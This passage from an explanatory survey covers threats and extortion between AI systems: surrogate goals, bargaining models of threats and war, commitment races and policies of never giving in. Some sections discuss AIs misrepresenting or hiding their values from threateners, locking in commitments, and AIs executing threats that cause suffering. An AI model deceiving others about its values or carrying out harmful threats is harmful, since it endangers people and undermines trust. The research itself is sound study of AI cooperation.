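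paulfchristiano replies that he doesn't mean an AI that follows narrow instructions such as starting a car company. He has in mind requests more like making the user money and keeping the user in control of it, with the AI acting on what the user would prefer after reflection. Applied to extortion, this would let the AI handle a particular demand better than its user could. But it would then need to know what the user would think about threats after reflection, and many people have never considered the question. Wei Dai also suspects that the phrase "short-term preferences" covers narrow wishes when Christiano argues that such an AI is safe and much broader ones when he argues that it can compete.

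### Would threateners know what the AI values?

Baumann notes that threats depend on what the threatener believes about the target's values, not on the values themselves. An AI might therefore protect people by hiding its concern for them or pretending to have none. He finds misrepresentation an interesting strategy but warns that the other side may detect it. Advanced AIs might be able to simulate each other faithfully, which would make a threatener hard to fool.

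An AI with human values would find it even harder to keep its values secret, because human values are public knowledge. Anyone who knows that an AI's developers tried to align it can guess that it dislikes torture. Outsiders would find it harder to tell how much the AI would give up to prevent torture, or whether the alignment had worked. A threatener might therefore know what to threaten and still misjudge whether the AI would give in.

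A false belief that an AI cares about people could also put them at risk, even if no AI does. Suppose a company advertises an AI as devoted to human welfare when it is indifferent. A rival AI that believes this claim might threaten to harm people, and then do so when the first AI refuses its demands. An AI's reputation for caring is enough to attract threats, though a threatener would presumably learn from repeated failures.

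An AI without human values would still leave people exposed to threats if they stayed in charge of it. A threatener could bypass the AI and threaten its operators, who care about people and can give the AI orders. The operators of Yudkowsky's early AI could still be useful targets, even though the AI itself, with its limited tasks and no full picture of human values, would not be.

### Protection by the AI

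An AI that cares about people has a reason to defend them, which the bare argument leaves out. Sotala and Gloor describe superintelligence as both a possible cause of suffering risks and a possible cure for them. If a fully aligned AI had no capable rivals, *t* would be close to zero, and if it had some, it might deter them.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* illustrates retaliation with an example. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. By the threshold formula for the threat game, Alice profits on average from committing to this threat if Bob concedes more than a third of the time. If Bob also has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money at a cost of $1,000 to himself, and he is certain to press it in retaliation, pressing Alice's button effectively costs her $2,500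 and Bob $11,000. She then needs him to concede more than 71 per cent of the time.

Retaliation makes threats less attractive, but it makes an executed threat worse for both sides, and it deters only if the threatener expects it. The essay also lists steps that a likely target could take before anyone threatens it. The target could agree with others on mutual defence, or hold its wealth as knowledge, which a threatener may have no use for. It could become so valuable a trading partner that threatening it would mean giving up profitable trade. The most vulnerable agents gain most from such measures, so AIs that care about people would have good reason to put resources into them.

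An AI can best defend people it can reach. An AI too weak to defend anyone would usually control little that a threatener wanted. The AI most exposed to threats would control a great deal but care about minds it couldn't protect, such as minds that a rival creates on the rival's own computers.

### Could laws stop threats of simulated suffering?

*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the prospect of retaliation, including legal prosecution, may be a main reason extortion is fairly rare today. In the same LessWrong discussion, one commenter hoped that laws would prevent people from enforcing threats of simulated suffering. The other thought this possible but far from certain, because an attacker could create the suffering privately on a computer, so the law would have to be more intrusive than anything people are used to. People might accept the loss of privacy if the threats did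 enough damage, but somebody could then misuse the means of enforcement to set up a totalitarian state.

The same commenter added that rogue states or powerful unaligned AIs would not agree to such laws if they expected to gain more from threats than they lost. The commenter also doubted that governments would act in time, since they had not solved the much easier problem of stockpiling reusable respirators before COVID-19. The first commenter agreed that legal protection was far from certain, so their remaining disagreement was mainly about how much the danger mattered compared with other problems in alignment.

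A law's deterrent effect depends heavily on how often offenders are caught. In the threat game, a penalty of 15 units every time a threat was carried out would raise the threatener's loss from 1 unit to 16, and committing to a threat would benefit the threatener only if more than 80 per cent of targets conceded. If the authorities caught one offender in twenty, the expected penalty would be 0.75 units, and the required concession rate would fall to about 30 per cent.

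Private computers can't hide the threat itself, because it has to reach its target to have any effect. The target could report it before anyone suffered, and the authorities might then know whose computers to inspect. This would help against a company or a person within their jurisdiction, but hardly at all against an AI strong enough to defy them.

### Suffering caused by an indifferent AI

Any comparison between aligned and indifferent AIs must also count the suffering that an indifferent AI might cause for reasons unrelated to threats against it. DiGiovanni mentions that such an AI might run painful simulations or force vast numbers of digital minds to do its computing. He also thinks an unaligned AI might be especially willing to start conflicts. A paperclip maximiser regards an empty universe and a human utopia as almost equally bad, so it may have little to lose by bargaining recklessly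 with anyone who stands in its way.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a good future counts as 0, a takeover by an indifferent AI that simply kills everyone loses 1 unit, and the worst executed threat loses 1,000. An aligned AI that otherwise brings about a good future would then be worse than the indifferent one only if the chance of that threat being carried out were above 0.1 per cent. If the indifferent AI also had a 1 per cent chance of causing equally bad suffering by other means, its expected loss would be about 11 units, and the threshold would rise to about 1.1 per cent.

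All these figures are invented, and someone who regards suffering as only a few times worse than extinction would set the threshold far higher. But they show that a small risk of suffering from the indifferent AI can outweigh everything else in the comparison. Someone who prefers an indifferent AI because of threats would have to believe that threats carried out against an aligned AI are more likely to cause extreme suffering than an indifferent AI is, and no published estimate supports that.

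DiGiovanni himself doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks, but mostly for other reasons. An aligned AI might spread sentient life without preventing its suffering, malevolent people might gain control of it, and partial success might produce a near miss. He thinks research on cooperation between AI systems is arguably more robust, because it addresses the conflicts in which AIs would make and carry out threats.

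## 2016 to 2019: surrogate goals as a way to redirect threats

An AI that cares about people gives its rivals a reason to threaten people. One proposed remedy is to add a surrogate goal, which is an aversion to something harmless, such as the existence of a particular useless object. The AI would care about people as much as before, but rivals might threaten to make the object instead. If the AI refused and a rival carried out that threat, nobody would be hurt.

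According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work as a researcher there in 2016. Baumann heard about the idea from Oesterheld in conversation, then coined the term and published the first post on it in 2017. Yudkowsky had independently considered a similar device to guard against sign errors. In *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) awarded Baumann's post $2,000 from a pool of more than 40 entries. They welcomed a more detailed treatment of failsafes in an AI's utility function.

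The idea of changing one's own preferences for strategic reasons is older than surrogate goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, cites Werner Raub's 1990 work on "preference adaptation". Raub applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

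### How the threat moves

In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money by threatening to kill her. Her utility function is *U*. She adds a term *V*, which makes her strongly averse to the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across, and from then on she maximises

*U*′ = *U* + *V*.

If *V* has enough weight, Bob can get the same money by threatening to make the sphere. Alice may well pay, because she now finds the sphere horrifying. But if she refuses and Bob makes it, she is still alive.

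Baumann thinks surrogate goals are more realistic for advanced AI systems than for people, who can't easily give themselves an aversion to platinum spheres. A principal could give the surrogate goal to a delegate that bargains on its behalf. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival who demands an asset and threatens to spend $100 on a marketing campaign against the principal. The principal makes the delegate care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 as about preventing the campaign. Burning the money costs the rival the same as the campaign would, and the delegate is just as likely to hand over the asset, so the rival can threaten to burn the money instead. If the delegate refuses, the rival burns $100 and the principal loses nothing.

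The threat against something the principal values is the default threat, and the one against the surrogate goal is the surrogate threat. To see what the change is worth, suppose that in the threat game the delegate concedes with probability 0.8 and the threatener always carries out a refused threat. Under a default threat, the principal expects to lose

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 100 = 23.2 units.

Carrying out a surrogate threat does not harm the principal, so the principal's expected loss is only the 3.2 units from concessions. The threatener's expected gain is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.0 units in both cases.

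| | Default threat | Surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's loss if the delegate concedes | 4 | 4 |
| Principal's loss if the threatener executes | 100 | 0 |
| Principal's expected loss | 23.2 | 3.2 |
| Threatener's expected gain | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The delegate itself expects to lose 23.2 units either way, because it counts the harmless event as a loss of 100. The protection depends on this difference between the delegate's values and the principal's. A delegate that secretly thought the event harmless would have no reason to concede, and a threatener who found this out would go back to threatening people.

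A surrogate goal doesn't necessarily make threats rarer, because the threatener still expects to gain 3.0 units from each one. The principal would be slightly better off even with seven times as many threats, losing an average of 22.4 units to seven surrogate threats instead of 23.2 to one default threat. But threateners would receive everything the principal lost, so Baumann also wants other measures against extortion.

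A surrogate goal could also help with AIs that care too little about people. In the earlier example, 30 per cent of AIs concede, the other 70 per cent refuse because they give human losses little weight, and people lose 71.2 units per threat on average. Suppose every AI had a surrogate goal and gave it the same weight as human losses. If threateners targeted the surrogates, they would still gain half a unit per threat, but people would lose only 1.2 units on average. Designers would not need to know how much an AI cared about people, as long as it responded to threats against the surrogate as it would to threats against people.

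### Leaving the threatener no worse off

Baumann calls a change to an agent's goals threatener-hostile if it makes threats against the agent less attractive and threatener-friendly if it makes them more attractive. He wants surrogate goals to be threatener-neutral, or as close to neutral as possible.

An agent could instead take a more hostile measure against threateners, such as committing never to give in, which might lead to fewer threats. But threateners would lose by this, so they might punish the agent to discourage others from doing the same. They would target the agent's original goals, because only that could deter an agent still deciding whether to change. Baumann does not think this argument is conclusive, and he allows that hostile measures may prove valuable. But he suggests adopting a surrogate goal first, so that punishment for any later measures falls on the surrogate. In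 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk similarly wrote that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

With a neutral surrogate goal, the principal also does not need to estimate how likely a threat is or whether it would succeed. Paying a possible threatener a fixed sum to stay away would require such estimates, because, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, the right sum depends on what the threatener would otherwise do.

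If both threats are worth exactly the same to the threatener, however, it has no reason to prefer the surrogate and may still threaten people. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 agenda addresses this by having the threatener lose slightly less when it executes the surrogate threat. In its example, the threatener gains 5 units if the target gives in, loses 2 by executing the default threat and loses 1.9 by executing the surrogate threat. The surrogate threat is never worse for the threatener and is better if the target refuses, so a rational threatener would choose it. The target loses 5 units by giving in, 10 from an executed default threat and nothing from an executed surrogate threat. If the target has a 0.8 chance of giving in, switching to the surrogate would raise the threatener's expected gain only from 3.60 to 3.62 units but cut the target's expected loss from 6 units to 4.

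Oesterheld and colleagues mention another solution, which is to make the delegate somewhat less likely to give in to default threats. This works if threateners notice the surrogate goal. A threatener that overlooked it would keep threatening people, and the delegate would then refuse more often than its principal wanted.

Neutrality is also hard to maintain as circumstances change. Bob might find it safer to threaten to make the sphere, since that is legal and a death threat is not. Better mining technology would make the sphere cheaper to produce, while heavy demand for platinum elsewhere would make it more expensive. Costs also differ between threateners. Baumann therefore suggests a rule that picks a surrogate for each situation, so that the cost of the surrogate threat tracks the cost of the default threat. Burning money comes fairly close to this, because the amount can match the cost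 of the threatened harm.

### Keeping the surrogate goal from interfering

Baumann chose platinum spheres because nobody is likely to make one by accident, so Alice can normally ignore them. A powerful AI that disvalues the spheres might still waste effort on preventing them. If it counts a sphere as a loss of 100 units and sees a 5 per cent chance that somebody will make one out of mischief, it would give up to 5 units to rule that out. The principal would gain nothing from this, and the loss would be greater than that from the average surrogate threat in the example above.

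Baumann prefers a dormant surrogate goal, which takes effect only when somebody makes a threat. The AI would be indifferent to spheres that people made for any other reason. But it would need to recognise serious threats reliably, and Baumann thinks training machine-learning systems to do so may be a critical problem in preventing the worst outcomes from AI.

The surrogate should also be separate from everything else the agent values. If Alice chose preventing murder as her surrogate goal, Bob could target both it and her original goal by threatening to kill her. Even with a separate surrogate, he might threaten to kill her and make the sphere as well, hoping a bigger threat would be more likely to work. Caring more about the sphere than about her life would not protect her from this. Baumann suggests making the aversion open-ended, so that Alice finds larger spheres worse. Bob could then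 make a bigger threat by choosing a larger sphere instead of also threatening her life.

In a more ambitious version, the surrogate event would be something good. When threatened, and only then, the AI would be averse to an outcome close to ideal by its original values, so a rival that carried out its threat would benefit everyone. Baumann considers this version especially brittle. It also seems hard to reconcile with neutrality, because bringing about a near-ideal world would usually take a rival far more effort than causing harm.

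### Making the new goal credible

Bob will keep threatening Alice's life if he thinks her new goal is a ruse. Baumann observes that this leaves her no worse off, because she still values her life and responds to the threat the same way as before. But the surrogate goal doesn't help her either.

Once Alice has changed, she also has an incentive to keep quiet, because she now really wants nobody to make the sphere and telling people about it invites threats. She would find it easier to announce the change beforehand. Designers could avoid this problem by giving an AI its surrogate goal from the start. The faithful simulations that would expose a false claim about the AI's values could also confirm a true one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 agenda suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of a statement. A target could use one to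 show that it had the surrogate goal without disclosing how it would respond to a particular threat.

An AI would find it harder to convince others through its behaviour that it has a surrogate goal. Baumann notes in the 2018 post *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people learn about an agent's values largely by watching what it does. An agent that keeps avoiding death evidently cares about survival. But a well-designed surrogate goal does not affect ordinary behaviour, so observers have no such evidence for it. An agent could pursue the surrogate a little to convince them, but that would waste resources. Baumann would prefer that developers build AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect.

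Observers may also judge an agent by the group it belongs to. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* gives the example of a fist fight, where an opponent aims for the face because people generally dislike being hit there. Opponents would not believe a fighter who claimed to mind a light tap on the chest even more, unless much of the population had adopted the same aversion. Baumann thinks this may partly explain why surrogate goals are rare in practice.

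The fist fight illustrates another difficulty. A punch may knock someone out so that they can't fight back, but a tap on the chest won't. Similarly, a rival that destroyed an AI's computers would weaken the AI as well as hurt it, so the rival might not accept a harmless substitute. Creating minds that suffer usually wouldn't give a threatener this advantage, so threats of that kind should be easier to redirect.

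### Private information and the price of a cheaper surrogate

In December 2019 Baumann published two short mathematical models of threats under incomplete information. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) starts with a threat game like the earlier one. If the target gives in, it loses *R* units to the threatener. If the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses *T* and the threatener loses *C*. A threat isn't credible if the target knows the threatener would lose by carrying it out, so Baumann assumes that only the threatener knows its payoff from doing so. That payoff might be positive, for example because of the threatener's reputation.

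To estimate how much the target would pay, he uses the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It selects the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, measured from what each would get without a deal. Let *a*, a number from 0 to 1, be the credibility of the threat. Without a deal, the target expects −*aT* and the threatener expects −*aC*. If the target pays *R*, it gains *aT* − *R* compared with no deal, and the threatener gains *aC* + *R*. The solution is the value of *R* that maximises

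(*aT* − *R*)(*aC* + *R*).

The derivative with respect to *R* is (*aT* − *R*) − (*aC* + *R*), and setting it to zero gives

*R* = *a*(*T* − *C*)/2.

Suppose the threat is fully credible, so *a* = 1, and *T* = 100. If the threatener loses 10 units by executing it, the target pays 45. If the designers add a surrogate goal that reduces the threatener's loss from making and executing the threat to 5 units, the payment rises to 47.5. The threatener can hold out for more because it has less to lose if the talks fail, so a surrogate goal that lowers this loss weakens the target's bargaining position.

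The surrogate goal may be worth the extra 2.5 units. If the talks fail with probability *f* and the threatener then always carries out the threat, the surrogate goal saves the principal 100*f* units on average but loses it 2.5(1 − *f*). The principal benefits overall if the talks fail more than about 2.4 per cent of the time.

If everyone knew the threatener's payoffs, the surrogate threat would need to be only slightly better for the threatener than the default threat, and the target would concede only slightly more in bargaining. This is impossible when only the threatener knows its payoffs. Let *x* be its payoff from executing the default threat and *y* its payoff from executing the surrogate threat. It chooses the surrogate if *y* is greater than *x*. If *w* is the chance of that, and *k* is the chance that the threatener carries out its threat, the surrogate goal reduces the target's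 expected loss by *k* × *T* × *w*. But when *y* is greater than *x*, the surrogate goal also makes the target concede *a*(*y* − *x*)/2 more in bargaining.

In Baumann's example, *x* and *y* each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and designers can choose how much higher *y* is on average. His formulas give these results for a fully credible threat:

| Average advantage of the surrogate to the threatener | Chance that it threatens the surrogate | Target's expected bargaining loss |
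|---|---|---|
| −1 | 24% | 0.10 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

If *T* is 100 and the threatener carries out one threat in five, the surrogate in the last row saves 19.7 units for a loss of 1.5. If the expected harm from execution is only half a unit in total, the same surrogate saves 0.49 units for the same loss of 1.5. In that case, only the surrogate in the first row would be worth having, and barely so.

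Baumann concludes that there may be a trade-off between preventing harm and keeping bargaining power, and that in some cases no surrogate goal may be worth adopting. He thinks a large *T* could still make one worthwhile. Threats of extreme suffering are the clearest case of a large *T*, though the advantage would shrink if the costs of such threats were also much harder to estimate. The exact numbers deserve little weight because Baumann says his assumption about what happens without a deal is debatable. He is mainly interested in the direction of the effects.

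### When the threatener is unsure about the surrogate

In the other model, the threatener lacks information. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) represents each goal's vulnerability by a single number. This number can reflect how much the target cares about the goal, how much the threatener would lose by carrying out a threat against it, and whether third parties would punish the threatener. The threatener estimates each number and threatens the surrogate only if it expects more utility from doing so.

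A threatener would probably know much more about a familiar goal, such as avoiding pain, than about an aversion to platinum spheres. Suppose the original goal has a known vulnerability of 10, while the surrogate's is equally likely to be 5 or 17, an average of 11. A threatener whose utility is proportional to vulnerability would choose the surrogate. But Baumann also considers a threatener that does very badly against a nearly invulnerable target and gains little from extra vulnerability beyond a certain point. Its utility is 1 − 1/vulnerability, which is 0.9 for the original goal and about 0.87 on average for the surrogate, so it would threaten the original goal even though the surrogate is more vulnerable on average.

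He works out this case for estimates that follow a lognormal distribution, which is plausible if vulnerability is the product of many independent factors. Let the logarithm of vulnerability have mean *m*₁ and variance *s*₁² for the original goal, and *m*₂ and *s*₂² for the surrogate. The threatener chooses the surrogate only if

*m*₂ − *s*₂²/2 > *m*₁ − *s*₁²/2.

If the threatener knows the original goal's vulnerability exactly, the surrogate has to be more than 2.7 times as vulnerable on average when *s*₂ is 1, and about 55 times as vulnerable when *s*₂ is 2. The second case would be a severe loss of bargaining power.

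Designers could perhaps raise *m*₂ by making the AI care more about the surrogate, but Baumann doubts that they could lower *s*₂ much, because it measures the threatener's uncertainty. If designers could make the AI's goals easier to inspect, the surrogate would need less extra vulnerability. He also says it is unclear whether real threateners have utility functions that make the trade-off so steep. If a threatener's utility rises faster and faster with vulnerability, uncertainty about the surrogate would make it a more attractive target.

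### Surrogate goals that protect surrogate goals

An AI with a surrogate goal really cares about that goal, so it has the same reason to protect it as the principal had to protect people. It might then adopt a second surrogate goal to draw threats away from the first, then a third, and so on. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 agenda warns that threateners must have a reason to prefer each new goal to the one before, so the target could end up giving away much more than it would with one surrogate goal.

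Small changes could compound. Suppose each new goal makes the AI count the threatened event as 1 per cent worse than the one before. Under the bargaining formula with *a* = 1 and *C* = 10, the AI pays 45 units at first. After 100 rounds it counts the loss as about 270 and pays about 130, which is more than the principal would have lost if the threatener had carried out the original threat.

The AI might also delete the surrogate goal to avoid being threatened. Yudkowsky rejected his own patch because of this problem, but Baumann thinks it can be overcome. The AI could commit to keeping its new utility function, perhaps by valuing this for its own sake. Making any change impossible could be a mistake, though, because the AI might later discover a good reason to change. Baumann adds that other agents might punish an AI for deleting the goal, because they would see this as an unfair way to improve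 its bargaining position.

A commenter on his post objects that an AI forbidden to change the goal could achieve the same result in other ways. It might change how it makes decisions to become harder to extort, or even destroy itself if it were averse enough to extortion. Another commenter suggests choosing an event that is about as hard for a threatener to bring about as the things the principal most wants to avoid. The AI would then destroy itself only in roughly the circumstances where the principal's own values would support it.

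Yudkowsky suggested basing the surrogate goal on a harmless event that happens occasionally anyway. This would remove the reason to delete the goal, but it conflicts with Baumann's wish for an event so rare that the AI can ignore it. A goal that stays dormant until somebody makes a threat may avoid this conflict. Before then, the AI has only its original goals, and it has no reason to remove a trigger that protects them. The difficulty could return once a threat had activated the surrogate.

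An agent might also get the benefit of a surrogate goal without changing its values. Under updateless decision theory, an agent works out the best policy for every situation it might face and follows that policy, instead of choosing the best action at each moment. If the best policy according to *U* includes taking threats to make spheres seriously, the agent will do so while still caring only about *U*. Because it doesn't care about the surrogate goal itself, it has no reason to protect it with another surrogate goal. It would still have to convince threateners that it would follow the policy and make concessions to prevent something it didn't mind.

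### Surrogate goals among many agents

Surrogate goals are also harder to use when several agents care about the same thing. Suppose Alice's relatives also want her to live, and each adopts a different surrogate goal. A threat to make the object one relative dreads pressures only that person, while a threat to kill Alice pressures the whole family, so Bob may prefer to threaten her life. This problem disappears if the relatives all share one surrogate goal. But agents whose original goals only partly overlap may not want to share one, because each could end up making concessions to stop threats that would otherwise be aimed mainly at somebody else.

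Baumann proposes a mapping that assigns a surrogate to every original goal and preserves the distances between goals, so that agents with similar goals get similar surrogates. Everyone would have to use the same mapping, even though the choice of surrogates is arbitrary. Some agents might gain by departing from it. They might pick an unusual surrogate in the hope of attracting fewer threats, or a common one if the agents that shared it were powerful enough to prohibit threats against it.

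This problem would be acute for AIs with human values, because they would all be averse to suffering. If only one of them adopted a surrogate goal, a threat to make people suffer would still put pressure on all the others.

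## 2020 to 2026: whether AI systems would make threats and carry them out

Nearly human values create the danger described only if some targets refuse threats and some threateners then carry them out. An executed threat leaves both sides worse off than almost any deal would have, and capable agents should be good at finding deals, so it is hard to explain why threats would be carried out. Political scientists have the same difficulty explaining war.

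### Why rational sides fight

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states would fight when a negotiated settlement would leave both better off. In his example, two states bargain over $100. Either can go to war, which costs each $20 and gives each a 50 per cent chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each state, and both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

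More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would do damage worth *c*ᴀ to A and *c*ʙ to B, as fractions of the prize. If neither side likes gambling, both prefer peace whenever A's share of the prize lies between *p* − *c*ᴀ and *p* + *c*ʙ. The width of this range is the total damage, so more destructive weapons leave more room for a deal.

Fearon thinks two things could stop rational states from reaching a peaceful settlement. The first is private information, combined with a reason to misrepresent it. If each state is sure it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. Rational states with the same information should agree about the odds, so each must know something the other doesn't, such as the strength of its army. They could tell each other, but a weak state gains by claiming to be strong, so a strong state's honest claim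 is hard to believe.

The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to war but one side would later have reason to break it. A declining state may attack a rising one because the rising state can't credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. Fearon also considers prizes that nobody can divide, but finds this explanation less compelling, since states can pay each other or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that this too is really a commitment problem, because the loser of a lottery may still decide to fight.

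Baliga and Sjöström (2024) conclude in *Causes of War* that a side's best bargaining strategy may include a calculated risk of war even when the parties can write and enforce any contract. When the sides have different information about the balance of power, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 agenda, by Jesse Clifton, applies this work to AI. It treats carrying out a threat as wasteful, like war, because the threatener spends resources on causing harm and may face retaliation or prosecution. In the threat game, private information can lead to threats being carried out even when no one makes a mistake, because a committed threatener may not know which targets will concede.

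### What AI systems could prove to each other

AI systems might be much better than states at sharing information and making promises. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask whether this would be enough to prevent conflict. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human capabilities.) In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, from the same series, Clifton suggests that an AI could let a rival inspect copies of it until the rival understood its commitments. Two AIs could also build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty.

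When AI systems can prove how strong they are, sometimes all of them do. The strongest proves its strength so that weaker ones give in without a fight. Rivals then know that any AI that has not offered proof is not the strongest, so the next strongest gains nothing by staying silent, and the same reasoning applies to each weaker AI in turn.

This can fail if the proof would expose a weakness. If an AI can show how likely it is to win only by revealing a secret weapon design, it may prefer to stay silent and risk a fight. Clifton proposes conditional disclosure, in which the rival first commits not to use the secret against the AI, and the two then settle the dispute by a lottery that gives each side the same odds as a war would. Alternatively, copies of the two AIs could inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires.

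Clifton gives several reasons why AIs might still fight. Redesigning themselves to be more transparent might take so long that they would fall behind their competitors. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they could inspect one another. Even very advanced civilisations might be so complex that others could learn how willing they were to fight only by running simulations that used a lot of resources.

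*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses the same kind of bargaining model for a conflict between AI and people. It argues that information failures are especially likely in such a conflict, partly because people struggle to measure an AI's capabilities and interpret how it works. Two AIs would avoid this problem only if they could understand each other much better than people understand them.

Partial progress could also make matters worse. If nobody believes threats, a rational agent has little reason to make them. Suppose better technology then makes commitments credible, and 80 per cent of targets concede. Agents now have reason to make threats, and they carry out the one in five that targets refuse. Clifton warns that more credible commitments could increase total losses in this way, and says that unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk supports the concern.

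### Two demands for 60 per cent

Clifton adds miscoordination to the causes in Fearon's account. In miscoordination, each side acts reasonably on what it expects of the other, but those expectations are wrong. Fearon assumes that the sides settle on an efficient outcome whenever they can.

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, April 2026) gives an example in which two AIs want the same resource. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of it, but the other can verify this only after a delay. Both may therefore lock in the demand before either sees what the other has done. The demands would then add up to 120 per cent, and neither successor could back down.

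An example shows why either AI would take the risk. Suppose that two flexible AIs split the resource equally, that a flexible AI accepts 40 per cent when the other is locked into demanding 60 per cent, and that conflict leaves both with nothing.

| One AI's choice | Its share if the other stays flexible | Its share if the other locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay flexible | 50 | 40 |
| Lock in 60 | 60 | 0 |

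Let *w* be the chance that the other AI locks in its demand. Locking in gives 60(1 − *w*) on average and staying flexible gives 50 − 10*w*, so locking in is better when *w* is below 0.2. If each AI puts the chance at 10 per cent, both lock in and get nothing. Even if their beliefs are accurate and each locks in a fifth of the time, both lock in during one encounter in 25.

AIs have more reason to be cautious when conflict is worse. If each AI lost 100 units in a conflict, instead of being left with nothing, locking in would be worthwhile only when *w* was below about 7 per cent. But an AI that underestimated *w* would then lose far more.

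DiGiovanni explains why it may not work to make the commitment revocable, so that each AI demands 60 per cent unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible demand. If one AI will back down when demands clash, the other can exploit it by demanding more. In the example, an AI that always prefers a small share to nothing would accept 10 per cent from a rival that had locked in 90. Each AI may therefore decide that an unconditional commitment is safer. An AI could instead refuse to go below 50 per cent, but that is a new fixed demand, and it would still clash with a locked demand for 60.

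Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes the general case of agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation arose. Such agents give in to credible threats and make threats whenever they expect to profit, so each wants to commit before the other does. Kokotajlo adds that who commits first depends on which commitments an agent already knows about when it chooses, and this need not match the order in time. An agent that keeps studying its rival may discover a commitment it has to yield to, so it has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully.

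In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each decide to resist and punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they are dividing 100 units and the second AI can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI about 67 and the second about 33, which is two thirds of each one's maximum. If each AI commits to the solution that gives it more, together they demand about 117 units. In Kokotajlo's story, the AIs meet years after making their commitments and are locked into all-out war.

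He says that if an AI with human values got into fights like this, people would wish they had built a paperclip maximiser. He describes his claims as weakly held and is not certain that the problem is big. He responds to the objection that threats and costly fights are rare among people today by saying that an AI could make a devastating commitment by altering its code, and that some AIs might be harder to retaliate against than people. He adds that people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where there is no government.

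Several proposals would make such clashes less damaging. Clifton mentions Yudkowsky's approach to bargaining between agents with different ideas of fairness, in which an agent sometimes accepts an unfair demand, but too rarely for its rival to gain from making one. If an AI thinks its rival deserves 40 units and the rival demands 60, the AI accepts slightly less than two thirds of the time. The rival gets slightly less than 40 units on average, so it would do better to ask for 40. If the rival can't change its demand, conflict still occurs about one time in three, compared with every time if both sides' demands were fixed.

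Agents could also commit in advance to another round of bargaining if their first commitments clash, and renegotiation programs develop this idea. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) went further, claiming that a superintelligence could escape the race by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

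### Never giving in

A target might avoid threats altogether if every threatener knew that it would never concede, because a rational threatener would then have nothing to gain. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's argument that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, unless another agent will accept a loss to punish the first agent's way of making decisions. Threatening a rock achieves nothing, and in his view an agent benefits from being able to respond to mutually beneficial offers, but not from being able to respond to threats.

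Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, supports this policy. It treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and recommends the output with the best consequences wherever that function matters. A threatener that predicts the target accurately is in effect computing the same function. If the output is "refuse", the threatener foresees the refusal and makes no threat. Updateless decision theory gives similar advice.

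In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a paper on the theory for a journal, calls its advice to refuse blackmail insane. Once a threat has been made, refusing can't prevent it, and giving in may be much less bad than suffering the harm. Defenders of the theory would say that an agent that reasons this way receives more threats. That reply is stronger for AIs than for people, since others might be able to inspect an AI's policy before deciding whether to threaten it.

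Refusal still leads to large losses if some threateners are undeterred. Suppose that every potential threatener would threaten a target that concedes, while only a fraction *e* would threaten a target that always refuses, and all of those would carry out the threat. Conceding loses 4 units per potential threatener, and refusing loses 100*e*, so refusing is better only if *e* is below 4 per cent. If the threatened harm were 10,000 units, *e* would have to be below 0.04 per cent. Deterrence therefore has to be almost perfect for the threats of extreme suffering that most worry researchers in this field.

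One reason a policy of refusing to give in to threats could fail is that threateners might not believe the AI would stick to it. An AI with human values would have to convince them that it would let people suffer terribly rather than hand over a modest sum. Its evident concern for people would make this hard to believe, unless the threateners could inspect how it makes decisions.

Some threateners may also be irrational, and *Iran and FDT* argues that a policy of never giving in deters only rational opponents. The essay also argues that Iran is the closest real example of a state with this policy, and that it is in a much worse position than it could be. Iran's position is weak evidence about how AIs would fare, because a state's troubles have many causes.

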